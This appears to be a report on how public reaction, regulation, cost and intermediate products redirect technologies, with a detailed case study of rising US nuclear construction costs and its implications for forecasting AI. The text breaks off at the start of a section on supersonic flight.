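# How public reaction, regulation, cost and intermediate products redirect technologies, and what this means for forecasting AI

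## What an imagined endpoint is and what can change the path to it

An imagined endpoint is the finished form and social role that people expect of a technology before it exists. Engineers, investors, novelists and governments all imagine such endpoints, but what arrives often differs. The American technology writer Kevin Kelly collected several examples in *Movable Futures*, an essay on his blog The Technium. For centuries people imagined flying machines with flapping wings, but the aeroplanes that engineers eventually built had fixed ones. In the 1950s people expected that everybody would one day wear a radio on the wrist, but they came to carry one in the pocket instead, in the form of the mobile phone.

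One of Kelly's two explanations for the gap is ignorance. Technical constraints mostly determine what a technology can be, and people who imagine it in advance do not yet know those constraints. They also predict other people's behavior badly. The flapping wing fits this explanation. The wish to fly stayed the same, but the early dreamers did not know that a machine is far easier to build if it separates lift from thrust.

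The wrist radio needs a different explanation, because no constraint prevents it any more. An Apple Watch sends and receives radio signals, but hardly anyone uses it as a walkie-talkie. People had found better ways to communicate, so they wanted something else on their wrists. Kelly argues that what people want changes as the first parts of a dream arrive. Forecasters will find this problem harder than the one about wings, where more study would have reduced the error because the facts about air were there to find. No study in 1955 could have found out what people would want from a wristwatch after years of owning mobile phones, because they did not form that preference until they had the phones.

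Kelly's remarks on AI mix changes in the technology with changes in what people call it. He argues that any science-fiction writer of eighty years ago would have called Amazon's voice assistant Alexa an AI, and that people today do not. In that case the meaning of "AI" changed, and the device may have turned out much as somebody pictured it. A change in meaning can make a forecast look wrong without any change in what people built, so it should not count as a change of path. Kelly's essay also doesn't count the imagined technologies that did come true, and it is mostly about users. He hardly mentions people who never wanted the technology, officials who can forbid it or firms that have to pay for it.

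Three more terms describe what happens between the imagined endpoint and the actual outcome. An intermediate stage is a partial version of the imagined endpoint that somebody builds, sells or uses first, and that can change what people want or allow next. The pocket phone was an intermediate stage on the way to the wrist radio. Social feedback means the responses of users, publics, courts, regulators, investors and workers that alter a technology's later development. A redirection is a lasting change from the imagined endpoint in a technology's timing, form, permitted uses or location. Identifying one requires evidence of what people expected at the time, preferably in writing, because memories change. Kelly warns that people may come to accept as "predicted" something that was never in the original dream.

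### Shared visions and the groups that settle a design

Some pictures of the future have far more institutional support than others. A government that expects cheap atomic electricity sets up agencies, trains engineers and votes budgets, whereas a novelist's flying car commits nobody to anything. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim, two scholars of science and technology, introduced the term sociotechnical imaginary for pictures with this kind of support. Their 2009 study compared nuclear power in the United States and South Korea to explain how a country's large technical projects and its sense of national identity shape each other, according to Nerlich (2015). Hendricks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne, in *Shaping the future*, trace how the concept was then extended beyond nations. By 2015 Jasanoff was defining imaginaries as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed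 visions of desirable futures", as quoted in the BSLS review of *Dreamscapes of Modernity* (2017). Her definition adds that these visions are based on a shared understanding of a social order that advances in science and technology make attainable and that also supports those advances.

An imaginary therefore includes a technological endpoint, a society to go with it, and institutions with a stake in both. This helps to explain why some expectations persist despite evidence against them. An established vision of a good future can also exclude a technology. Researchers at the Program on Science, Technology and Society at Harvard describe a stable image of Austria as a country free of nuclear power and genetically modified food, and they treat this refusal as an imaginary in its own right.

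Imaginaries concern what nations and institutions want, while a second body of work studies who decides what the object itself will look like. In *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, Pinch and Bijker (1984) use the bicycle as their example. The usual history traces a direct line from the high-wheeled Ordinary, later nicknamed the Penny-farthing, to the modern safety bicycle, and presents all other designs as amusing aberrations. Pinch and Bijker argue that this line exists only in hindsight. In the 1880s the Ordinary had several serious rivals, among them the Xtraordinary of 1878, the Facile of 1879 and the Club Safety of 1885. Manufacturers sold some of these commercially, while Lawson's Bicyclette, which has an important place in the linear history, failed on the market.

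To explain why some variants survived, they look at "relevant social groups", sets of people who attach the same meaning to an object. A difficulty with the machine becomes a problem to solve only if some group experiences it as one. Young athletic men, women who wanted to ride and people who hated bicycles each attached a different meaning to the Ordinary. Opponents count as a relevant group too, and one clergyman who toured by bicycle reported that people threw stones at him and pushed sticks into his wheels. Convention kept women off the Ordinary almost entirely. In 1885 a magazine advice column told a young woman that cycling was not in itself sinful and might be excusable if she had no other way to reach church on a Sunday.

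The air-filled tyre shows how such disagreements end. According to *The Social Construction*, lecture notes from the University of Missouri–St. Louis that summarise this research, Dunlop offered the tyre as a cure for vibration. Few people liked it. It was ugly and awkward to engineer, and sporting cyclists did not mind vibration. The tyre won them over because it made bicycles faster. Pinch and Bijker use the word closure for the point at which the groups stop disagreeing about a design. They class this case as closure by redefinition of the problem, since the tyre succeeded as a way to go faster rather than as the cure for vibration Dunlop had offered. After 1898 riders and makers took the diamond frame and air tyres for granted.

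Klein and Kleinman argue in *The Social Construction of Technology* that technical facts leave room for several designs, so the design that results could have been different. This claim opposes technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society mainly adapts. According to Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026), that view still dominates public talk about AI, whatever academic specialists think. The bicycle only partly supports Klein and Kleinman's claim, because physics made air tyres faster, while social groups decided which physical property mattered. *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes*, a follow-up on a later generation of bicycles, also criticises the social construction approach for saying too little about how its social groups come to exist and for separating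 a design's history from the wider society. Both gaps matter for technologies more consequential than bicycles, where the groups include governments and are far from equal in power.

### Path dependence and lock-in

When several designs are possible, which one prevails may depend on the order of early events as well as on the designs' merits. Economists call such a process path dependent. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985), the best-known statement of the idea, argues that much earlier events, including ones dominated by chance, can have an important influence on the outcome.

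The simplest model is the Polya urn, named after the mathematician George Polya. Hand, in *History Matters*, sets it out for economics students. An urn holds one red and one blue ball. Somebody draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same colour, and then repeats this many times. Each ball can stand for a customer who chose one of two competing products. Four draws might go like this:

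| Draw | Urn before | Chance of blue | Result | Urn after | Blue share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 blue, 1 red | 1/2 | blue | 2 blue, 1 red | 67% |
| 2 | 2 blue, 1 red | 2/3 | blue | 3 blue, 1 red | 75% |
| 3 | 3 blue, 1 red | 3/4 | red | 3 blue, 2 red | 60% |
| 4 | 3 blue, 2 red | 3/5 | blue | 4 blue, 2 red | 67% |

In general, if k of the first r draws were blue, the chance that the next is blue is (k + 1)/(r + 2).

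At the start nobody can say where the share of blue will end up, as the first two draws show. The chance of two blues is 1/2 × 2/3, or one third. The chance of two reds is also one third, which leaves one third for one of each. The urn is therefore equally likely to hold one, two or three blue balls out of four. Likewise, after 98 draws the urn holds 100 balls, and every number of blue balls from 1 to 99 is equally likely. By contrast, 98 tosses of a fair coin will nearly always give close to half heads.

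Yet the share of blue balls settles down in each run of the urn. One reason is that each new ball changes the share less as the urn fills. The first draw moves the blue share by 17 percentage points, while a draw from an urn of a thousand balls moves it by less than a tenth of a point. The other reason is that nothing pulls the share back towards one half. With three blue balls out of four, the next draw takes the share to 80% with a chance of 3/4 or to 60% with a chance of 1/4, so the average is still 75%. Hand recommends that each student in a class run the simulation once. They will all see the share settle, but at different values. A forecaster who arrives after fifty draws can predict the final share with a typical error of seven percentage points or less, but could not have made a useful prediction before the first draw with the same understanding of the process.

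This simple urn is path dependent, but it does not produce lock-in, in which an early choice becomes too costly to reverse. A colour with 30% of the balls can keep that share indefinitely. A model of lock-in has to give the popular option more than its proportional share of new choices, so Hand replaces the straight-line rule with an S-shaped curve. Under his settings, a first blue draw raises the chance of a second to about 84%, compared with 67% in the simple urn. After two blues, the chance of a third is about 93%, compared with 75%. An even split is now unstable, and one colour soon makes up almost all the balls. David draws on a general theorem by the economist W. Brian Arthur and colleagues, under which one option's share tends to 100% with probability one if the advantages of popularity grow without limit. Nobody can know in advance which option it will be.

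Hand also tries the simple rule, without the S-curve, on the real contest between three types of nuclear reactor. The US Navy's submarine research had taught engineers more about light-water reactors than about the other two types, so he starts light water with four balls and gives gas-graphite and heavy-water reactors one each. In ten runs of thirty draws, light water came first nine times, with final shares anywhere from 28% to 81%. Its real share at the end of the 31 years under study was about 70%. The resemblance proves little, because the starting numbers, which Hand calls arbitrary, already give light water two thirds of the urn. The exercise does show that a head start can be enough, since the model includes no costs or measure of efficiency. It also has no regulators or protesters, and Hand points out that it leaves out pricing strategy and advertising.

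David uses the typewriter to explain how an early lead turns into lock-in outside an urn model. Christopher Latham Sholes arranged the QWERTY keyboard in the years before 1873, partly to stop the metal typebars from jamming. When touch typing appeared in the late 1880s, instructors taught it on that layout. Employers then wanted machines their typists already knew how to use, and typists wanted to learn the layout employers used. Each new user made the system cheaper for the next. Retraining a typist was expensive and changing the keys on a new machine was not, so manufacturers adapted to the typists. *Path Dependence*, an article in the EH.net encyclopedia of economic history, describes the same pattern in railways, where new lines nearly always took the gauge of the lines they connected to, even when their engineers preferred another.

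Researchers dispute whether the typewriter industry locked in to a bad keyboard. David called QWERTY "the wrong system", citing US Navy experiments of the 1940s in which the rival Dvorak layout repaid the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work. In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior. Kay (2011) replied in *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY* that three studies Liebowitz and Margolis cite found an advantage for Dvorak of 2.3%, 5% and 6.2%, and that in open competition even a slightly better layout should win unless something blocks it. He also concluded that QWERTY was close to the best available solution to the jamming problem of 1873. The evidence for path dependence is therefore stronger than the evidence for serious waste. David later wrote that judging the economic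 significance of path dependence requires specifying what would have happened otherwise, which is difficult.

### The dilemma of control

Lock-in makes it hard to steer a technology on purpose. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the problem in a 1980 book. In a passage quoted in Edge's *The Collingridge Dilemma*, he wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", and that by the time the need is apparent, change has become expensive and slow. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) quotes a fuller version, which specifies that a technology's harmful social consequences are what people cannot predict early on. Control is later lost for political as well as technical reasons. People and institutions adjust their behaviour to a technology once it is in use, and *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law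 review article, explains that the groups that form around it then have an interest in its continuing.

Collingridge proposed remedies for his dilemma, though Genus and Stirling complain that later writers cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with the remedies. He recommended keeping several technical options open, preferring designs whose mistakes people can correct, and building systems from many small units instead of a few very large ones that depend on specialised and costly infrastructure. A partial version of a technology in limited use can reveal some of the consequences while the investment is still small, though how much it reveals depends on how closely it resembles the later version. Genus and Stirling also point out that even when nobody yet has working knowledge of a given technology, knowledge about a class of similar decisions may be enough to avoid the biggest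 mistakes, which is the main reason to compare technologies.

### Four channels and four kinds of change

The comparison of cases below uses two lists. The first covers what can redirect a technology: public reaction, regulation, cost and intermediate products.

Public reaction includes protest, fear, enthusiasm and refusal to buy, and it can come from people who will never use the technology, like the villagers with their stones. Regulation covers binding decisions by public authorities, such as licences, bans, safety standards and court rulings. The two often occur together, but an agency may act without public pressure, and the public may reject something legal.

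Cost means the expense of developing, building and running the technology, relative to what buyers will pay and the price of alternatives. Sholes's typewriter sold for $125 in the depression of the 1870s, and by 1878 the enterprise was close to bankruptcy without any opposition or regulation. Cost is also the hardest channel to interpret, because part of it comes from materials and physics, which are not social feedback, while another part may come from a safety rule, a lawsuit or a delay caused by protesters. When a technology turns out too expensive, we don't know why until someone traces where the expense came from.

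Intermediate products, which are partial versions of the imagined endpoint, can redirect a technology. One may satisfy enough of the original want that nobody pays for the rest, as the pocket phone did for people who wanted a wrist radio. It may also reveal a use that its makers had not considered, as the air tyre did, or create trained users and suppliers who have reasons to keep things as they are.

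The second list covers what can change: timing, form, permitted uses and place. A technology may arrive decades late, or stop and start again. It may take a different form, as aircraft did with fixed wings. Law or custom may allow it only for some purposes or some people, as when custom excluded women from riding the Ordinary bicycle. It may also flourish in one country while a neighbour such as Austria keeps it out. These changes have different implications for the endpoint. A delay is compatible with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, which holds that all important capabilities within reach will be achieved unless research effectively stops. A lasting change of form or permitted use can also be compatible with the conjecture, but it can make a forecast of the technology's role in daily life badly wrong.

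This report compares nuclear power, supersonic passenger flight, nanotechnology, human embryo technology, self-driving cars and AI. *Traversing Technology Trajectories* (2021) made part of this comparison earlier, between driverless cars, nanotechnology and biotechnology. It argues that the promises that attract investment to a new technology can also make it harder for the technology to be accepted later, because they challenge existing social safeguards. The imagined endpoint may therefore provoke some of the feedback that changes it. In the extreme case, a forecast of disaster becomes false because people act on it.

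All six technologies were chosen because their redirection is documented, which creates a selection effect. The cases can show that a channel is able to redirect a technology, and by what steps, but not how often this happens, because technologies that arrived roughly as people had pictured them were never considered.

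## Nuclear power and the rise in its construction costs

A nuclear power station splits uranium atoms in a reactor (fission) and uses the heat to make steam that drives a turbine. The most famous forecast about nuclear power dates from 1954, before any American utility sold nuclear electricity. Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), told an audience of science writers that the next generation would "enjoy in their homes electrical energy too cheap to meter". In the same passage he forecast an end to great regional famines, fast and safe travel under the sea, and a much longer human lifespan.

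Thomas Wellock, the historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), rejects the claim by defenders of the industry that Strauss meant fusion, the joining of light atoms, which the AEC was then studying in secret. In the NRC's *Too Cheap to Meter*, he reports finding nothing in Strauss's papers to suggest that the speech referred to fusion. The AEC staff's suggestions for the speech concerned the fission programme. A few days after the speech, when radio interviewers asked Strauss about commercial power from "atomic piles", an early name for fission reactors, he repeated the forecast and said he hoped to live to see it. When he revealed the fusion programme in 1955, he called it a very long-range prospect.

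Wellock also concludes that Strauss spoke only for himself. Strauss had told the audience that a serious government body should not indulge in predictions, but that he, as an individual, would. His prediction annoyed the electricity industry, and the president of one Ohio utility called "too cheap to meter" a myth because fuel made up so little of a customer's bill. The engineers and utilities who would build the reactors therefore never shared Strauss's prediction, so it is fairer to judge what came later against the expectation that reactors would get cheaper as companies built more of them.

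Building the plant accounts for 60–80% of the cost of nuclear electricity, according to *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023), an analysis by the US think tank IFP. Even if uranium were free, most of that cost would remain. For a gas-fired plant, by contrast, fuel makes up as much as 70% of the cost.

### Wright's law and the American experience

The usual reason to expect falling costs is Wright's law, named after the aeronautical engineer Theodore Wright, who described the pattern for aircraft in 1936. If C(1) is the cost of the first unit, the cost of the nth is

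C(n) = C(1) × n^(−b)

where b measures how fast costs fall. Each doubling of n multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so every doubling cuts it by the same percentage, which engineers call the learning rate. A learning rate of 20% requires 2^(−b) = 0.8, which gives b ≈ 0.32. If the first unit costs 100, the second then costs 80, the fourth 64 and the hundredth about 23. The early units bring most of the savings, because the producer needs one more unit for the first doubling and fifty more to get from the fiftieth to the hundredth.

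Nuclear planners assumed that costs would fall modestly with each doubling of capacity. In *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) found published learning rates for reactors of between 1% and 10%. They then estimated the actual rate from the construction costs of 107 American plants and got −115%, which means that each doubling of the country's total nuclear capacity was associated with a cost 2.15 times as high.

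| Doublings of output | Cost with a 20% learning rate | Cost with the US rate of −115% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 80 | 215 |
| 2 | 64 | 462 |
| 3 | 51 | 994 |

A negative learning rate does not prove that building reactors makes them more expensive. Wages, safety rules and reactor sizes all changed during the same years, but the formula relates cost only to cumulative output. An average over many reactor types could also hide savings within each type. Eash-Gates and colleagues checked for this by looking separately at the four standard designs that American utilities built most. Costs rose in all four, and in three the first plant was the cheapest, though plants that shared a reactor design still differed in other ways.

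### The dispute over the cost figures

Most early research on reactor costs covered only the United States and France. In *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016) covered 349 reactors in seven countries, or 58% of all reactors built worldwide. They compared overnight costs, which exclude interest as if each plant were built in a single night, and concluded that nuclear technology has no inherent tendency to become more expensive.

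Pielke (2026), in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, reports their main figures in 2010 dollars. American costs rose from roughly $1,000 per kilowatt of capacity in the 1960s to nearly $11,000 for plants completed after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. South Korea's costs fell. Its first commercial reactor, begun in 1972, cost $3,527 per kilowatt, and two begun in 1997 cost $1,690 per kilowatt. The most recent Korean reactors in the data cost somewhat more, between $1,762 and $2,061.

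Koomey, Hultman and Grubler, who had written earlier studies of American and French costs, objected strongly in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"* (2016). They argued that leaving out interest hides much of what went wrong, because interest builds up for longer when a plant takes longer to build. Eash-Gates and colleagues cite figures that put interest at about 35% of the total cost of American plants begun in the mid-1960s and about 65% for those begun a decade later. At those shares, the same overnight cost of 100 would have led to a total cost of about 154 for a plant in the earlier group and 286 for one in the later group.

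They also criticised the data. The French figures came from a national audit that had excluded €10 billion of engineering, labour and start-up costs from a total overnight cost of €73 billion. The Korean figures came from the country's nuclear utility and had not been independently audited. The critics dismissed the falling costs of the earliest American reactors as irrelevant because those were small demonstration plants. They also pointed out that South Korea was the only country on the paper's own graphs where costs seemed to fall in the modern era.

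Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip (2017), in *Apples and oranges*, replied that financing arrangements differ so much between countries and periods that including them would obscure any trend in the cost of construction itself. They also accused their critics of confusing a rise in cost from one plant to the next with overruns on a single plant. In *A Conversation with Jessica Lovering* (Reimers, 2016), Lovering rejected the charge of cherry-picking, saying that the original paper had shown rising costs in the United States, Germany, Canada and Japan. She added that American overnight costs rose even after a correction for longer construction times.

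Investors have to pay the interest, so total cost decides whether anybody orders a reactor, but overnight cost is better for finding out what changed on the building site. The objection about Korea is harder to answer. Lovering and Nordhaus worked at the Breakthrough Institute, which campaigns for nuclear power. The institute's page on *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* offers the cost data for download, but publishing the data does not make up for the missing audit.

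Evidence from China supports the idea that costs can fall, but it has a similar weakness. In *Breaking the Cost Escalation Curse on Nuclear Power*, a talk at Harvard's Belfer Center, Liu described a general decline in costs and attributed it to Chinese suppliers replacing foreign ones. Audited costs were not available, so he assembled his figures from news reports, yearbooks and environmental filings. Construction times are easier to check, and Eash-Gates and colleagues note that China, Japan and South Korea have all built faster than the global median since 1990. Long construction and high cost tend to go together, so the shorter construction times make the reported Asian costs more believable, although they cannot confirm any particular figure. Whichever side is right about Korea, American costs did rise, and unusually steeply.

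### How much of the rise came from safety rules

Eash-Gates and colleagues used a US Department of Energy database that divides the cost of one standard type of plant into 61 accounts, such as the turbine or the engineering office. They calculated each account's share of the increase in the plant's total cost between 1976 and 1987. Indirect costs accounted for 72% of the increase. These are the costs of work that supports construction, including design engineering, purchasing, site supervision and temporary buildings. Direct costs cover the materials, labour and equipment for the plant itself.

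The reactor design in the database did not change over those years, so a bigger or better machine cannot explain the increase. The database's last update, in 1988, attributed it to the growing number of safety rules and standards, owners' and designers' reactions to them, crews redoing finished work, managers' preoccupation with inspections, and low morale. The update did not give each cause's share, so the 72% shows where the money went but not how much of it was due to the rules.

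To get closer to causes, the researchers modelled one component in detail, the containment building. This is the airtight shell of steel and concrete that keeps radioactive material in during an accident. In simplified form, the direct cost of each part is

cost = V × (p + w/v)

where V is the volume of material, p its price, w the hourly wage and v the volume that one worker installs in an hour. If v halves, the labour cost of every cubic metre doubles. That is roughly what happened to concrete between 1976 and 1987. Steel workers' productivity fell by 40%. Productivity in American construction as a whole fell too, but nuclear sites lost it five to six times as fast.

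Between 1976 and 2017 the direct cost of the containment building more than doubled. Eash-Gates and colleagues attribute about 30% of the increase to safety staff and inspectors interfering with the work on site. This figure is often applied too broadly. IFP's analysis, for example, applies it to the cost of whole plants, although the containment building's direct cost was only 3–4% of a plant's total in 1976 and 1987. The 30% may also be too low for the building itself, because the study puts new designs and falling worker performance into separate categories, and safety rules probably contributed to both.

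*What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, by the research group AI Impacts, makes a much larger claim, that safety oversight raised American construction costs tenfold. In the group's underlying case study, *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s and took 2.4 times as long to build. That ninefold increase is the entire rise in overnight costs, so attributing all of it to oversight ignores any contribution from wages, poor management or larger and more complicated plants.

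Several comparisons suggest a smaller effect. St. Lucie-2, a Florida reactor under construction at the time of the Three Mile Island accident, took six years to build and cost $3,100 per kilowatt, according to the Breakthrough Institute. The most expensive plants under the same federal regulator cost more than three times as much. AI Impacts' own appendix puts South Korean construction costs at a quarter of American ones, and that gap reflects every difference between the two countries, not just regulation. A 1980 study cited by IFP found that regulation between the late 1960s and the mid-1970s raised plant costs by 176%, to 2.8 times the earlier level.

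The 30% figure also gives a rough test, if we pretend that it holds for whole plants and the whole period. When a cost rises from 1 to 9, 30% of the increase is 2.4, so regulation alone would have raised it to 3.4. None of these estimates is precise, and the 1980 study ends before the new requirements that followed Three Mile Island. Still, they make it plausible that regulation multiplied costs about threefold, and perhaps more at the worst sites, but they don't support a factor of ten.

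### How protest and accidents led to lost experience

The cost of building American nuclear plants was rising long before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, where part of a reactor core melted. Political scientists call such an event a focusing event, meaning an accident, scandal or disclosure that suddenly puts a technology on the public agenda. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Costs* quotes a government report that found costs rose 15–20% in the year to March 1968. The causes included higher labour and material costs, higher interest rates and changing safety requirements. The Cato Institute's *Would Carbon Tax Rejuvenate Nuclear Energy* reports that construction costs rose by 190% within the group of 48 reactors that were begun after 1967 and came into service before the accident.

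In the early 1960s, local protesters stopped a proposed nuclear plant at Bodega Bay, north of San Francisco and close to the San Andreas fault. Their campaign exposed a gap in the safety rules. According to IFP, nobody designing nuclear plants had considered earthquakes before that proposal, and later analysis showed that the danger was far more widespread than engineers had thought. Similar local campaigns grew into national organisations.

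In 1971 a federal court ruled in the Calvert Cliffs case that every new plant needed an environmental review. Pielke reports that the decision affected 88 reactors awaiting permits, under construction or seeking licences. Between 1971 and 1978 the number of official guides on acceptable design and construction grew from 21 to 143.

The rules raised costs most when they applied to a plant that was already partly built. A designer can easily plan for a pipe to pass through a beam, but once the beam is in place, somebody has to cut a hole, reinforce the steel or reroute the pipe while other crews wait. At the Diablo Canyon plant in California, even a small change to stop two parts from colliding needed a written record, an engineer's evaluation, a new drawing and an approval. There were thousands of such changes, and each took days or weeks. A 1980 survey of craft workers on nuclear sites found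 that they lost 11 hours a week waiting for materials and tools, and nearly six hours redoing work.

Three Mile Island made this worse. IFP reports an estimate that the new safety requirements added 10% to the labour costs and 15% to the material costs of a new plant. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus found that plants under construction at the time of the accident that opened afterwards had a median overnight cost 2.8 times that of earlier plants and took 2.2 times as long to build. Other causes also raised the cost of those plants, so the increase isn't strictly comparable with the estimate for new plants, but the difference suggests that a safety rule adds far more to costs when it is introduced during construction.

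Long construction times discouraged new orders. American plants of the 1960s typically took 40 to 60 months to build, but by the late 1970s the same reactor types often took 150 to 200. Utilities paid interest throughout construction without knowing the final cost. In Washington State, the estimate for a group of plants rose from $4.1 billion to over $24 billion, and the utility cancelled several of them and defaulted on $2 billion of bonds. Regulation was only one of the reasons orders stopped. Koomey and colleagues also blame competition and unpredictable growth in electricity demand, and point out that 40% of American cancellations came before Three Mile Island.

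After the accident, no American company began a new reactor until 2009. Under Wright's law, costs fall only while construction continues, but the workers retired and the suppliers left the business. AI Impacts describes a loop in which opposition and regulation reduce the number of plants, builders learn less about building cheaply and safely, and the high cost discourages further orders.

The next American projects showed how much experience the industry had lost. Builders in South Carolina abandoned two reactors in 2017 after spending $9 billion. Builders in Georgia completed two more, at Vogtle, for about $35 billion, against an initial estimate of $14 billion. Pielke cites a Department of Energy report that blames an inexperienced workforce, incomplete engineering at the start, late deliveries and components, 40–80% of which failed their tests. According to the same report, the second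 Vogtle reactor cost less than the first, as Wright's law would predict, but two reactors are too few to establish a trend.

Experts misjudged the cost even after construction had begun. The Richmond Fed's *Nuclear Reactions* describes a $20 bet between two economists on whether the Vogtle reactors would cost less than $4,200 per kilowatt, excluding interest. Geoffrey Rothwell of Stanford bet that they would. The actual cost was about $7,730 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars.

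### What national institutions changed in France, South Korea and Italy

France built nuclear reactors quickly after the 1973 oil crisis, and nuclear power came to supply about 70% of its electricity. The government announced the programme, known as the Messmer Plan, without a public or parliamentary debate. France also had large anti-nuclear protests, but the protesters had fewer ways to stop a project. The national utility built the same design many times, and reactors in its main early series usually took 65 to 90 months to build. Liu found that costs stayed stable within each design and rose when the utility moved to a larger and more complicated one.

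Standard designs also made it easier to respond to an accident. France had many reactors under construction when a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in the Soviet Union in 1986. Lovering told Reimers that the French could apply a small set of solutions to all of them, whereas American engineers after Three Mile Island had to improvise for plants that all differed. However, a central authority did not guarantee low costs. When France started building again with a new design at Flamanville, it had long delays and cost overruns, as the Americans did.

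South Korea avoided the expensive experimental phase by importing large foreign reactors. In 1984 it chose a single standard design, and one state-owned utility built it repeatedly. But this arrangement meant that one problem could affect several plants at once, as happened when a scandal over forged safety certificates for parts broke in 2012. The reactors then under construction took 72 to 79 months to build, compared with 50 to 58 for those just before them.

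Arnulf Grubler, one of the critics of the 349-reactor study, reads the French record differently. He argues that each generation of reactors adds safety systems and complexity, so costs rise with the technology itself. South Korea and Japan are the standard counterexamples because they improved existing designs in small steps, but Japanese costs also rose, from $1,300–2,400 per kilowatt for reactors begun through the late 1970s to $2,200–5,700 for those begun from the 1980s onwards. Institutions clearly affected how steeply costs rose, though only South Korea and China report avoiding a rise for long.

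Italy's decision to abandon nuclear power had little to do with construction costs. In 1987, the year after Chernobyl, Italians voted on three technical questions about nuclear power, and the anti-nuclear side won each with 70–80% of the vote. Italy had shut all four of its plants by 1990. A later government planned new reactors, calling the shutdown a mistake that had cost over €50 billion. In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan, and 94% of Italian voters rejected the plan in a referendum later that year.

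Fukushima had different effects elsewhere. Germany, which had reversed an earlier decision to leave nuclear power, set a firm date for leaving and closed its last reactors in April 2023. Japan shut down all its reactors and later restarted some of them. China kept building but moved to newer designs that it considered safer, and the first reactor of each design cost more. The Japanese government has attributed one death to radiation from the accident. Each country's response depended less on the number of victims than on who could make the decision.

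AI Impacts cites research estimating that closing half of Germany's nuclear plants added $1.6 billion a year in operating costs and caused 1,100 early deaths a year from air pollution, because other power stations burned more coal. For the United States, it estimates that not having cheaper reactors adds $16 billion a year in direct costs, assuming they would have replaced coal for a fifth of the country's electricity. If they had replaced gas instead, AI Impacts finds almost no direct saving, and gas had already displaced much American coal by 2022.

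### The revival of 2025 and 2026

Political support for nuclear power in the United States has grown again, partly because of AI's demand for electricity. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Social Costs of an AI-Led Nuclear Energy Renaissance* (2025) reports that data centres are expected to use 12% of American electricity by 2028, up from 4.4%. In May 2025 President Trump called for a fourfold increase in nuclear output within 25 years and signed four executive orders on nuclear energy, including one that ordered a reform of the NRC. Guerra and Khlaaf, writing for the AI Now Institute, warn that such pressure will lead regulators to accept higher radiation risks for the sake of AI. Congress had already passed laws in 2019 and 2024 directing the NRC to license new designs faster, so the push for reform began before the AI boom.

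Technology companies have begun to buy nuclear power and finance reactors. Google agreed in 2024 to buy power from several reactors that the start-up Kairos plans to build, and Meta said in 2026 that it would help pay for up to eight from TerraPower, which Bill Gates founded, according to the Hindustan Times' *America's First Commercial Nuclear-Power Projects in a Decade Just Broke Ground*. Microsoft has backed a plan to reopen the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island.

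Restarting an existing plant avoids most of the problems of building a new one but still takes time. Palisades, a Michigan plant that shut in 2022, has a federal loan of up to $1.52 billion to restart. Its owner was still working on the restart in the second half of 2026, according to The Western Journal's *AI's Power Hunger Was Just Given a Nuclear Answer* (2026).

New construction has also started on a small scale. TerraPower received its NRC permit in March 2026 and began building in Wyoming on 23 April, according to POWER Magazine's *TerraPower's Kemmerer 1 Enters Construction* (2026). The reactor will produce 345 megawatts, about a third of the output of a large conventional reactor, and TerraPower's chief executive has promised to build it in 42 months. Kairos broke ground in Tennessee the same month on a plant of up to 50 megawatts. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal utility,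 later received a permit for another small reactor.

On 9 November the NRC approved four small reactors that X-energy wants to build at a Dow chemical plant in Texas. The review took less than 18 months, a record for a case with contested hearings, according to Martucci (2026), in *Another novel nuclear project gets green light to start construction*. But a faster review doesn't ensure that a company will invest. Dow is not expected to make its final investment decision before 2028, and the nuclear plant would open well into the 2030s. Young (2026), in *Is nuclear finally moving faster?*, adds that costs remain high and some projects are still in trouble.

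Large reactors appear to be further off in the United States. *The Nuclear Company Proposes 6.6-GW AP1000 Nuclear Campus in Kentucky* (Patel, 2026) reports that a developer called The Nuclear Company announced plans in October 2026 for up to six of them in Kentucky, using the AP1000, the design built at Vogtle. *AI Makes Nuclear Viable, Not Yet Inevitable*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that this design is the best place to start because American workers and suppliers now have experience with it, and cites an estimate that the next one could cost at least 25% less. China has many large reactors under construction, and its nuclear output rose from nothing in the early 1990s to 62% of the American level by 2025.

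The preference for small reactors is a response to rising construction costs. Koomey and colleagues argue that solar panels and wind turbines became cheap because factories make them in huge numbers, while crews build each large reactor on its own site. Small reactors could move some of that work into factories, so forecasters assign them the highest learning rates. Those savings depend on repeat orders. Pielke cites a Department of Energy estimate that suppliers need commitments for five to ten identical reactors before they will invest and costs will fall meaningfully. But the American projects of 2026 use four different designs, cooled by liquid sodium, molten salt, gas and ordinary water.

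## Supersonic passenger flight and the sonic boom

In the 1960s governments and airlines expected supersonic jets to take over long-distance passenger travel. In November 1962 Britain and France agreed to build the Concorde together. The head of the US Federal Aviation Agency (FAA, renamed the Federal Aviation Administration in 1967) warned President Kennedy that the US would lose over 50,000 jobs if the Concorde succeeded, and that an American president might conceivably fly in a foreign aircraft one day. The American effort to build a supersonic jet gained momentum in June 1963, when Pan American Airlines took options on six Concordes.

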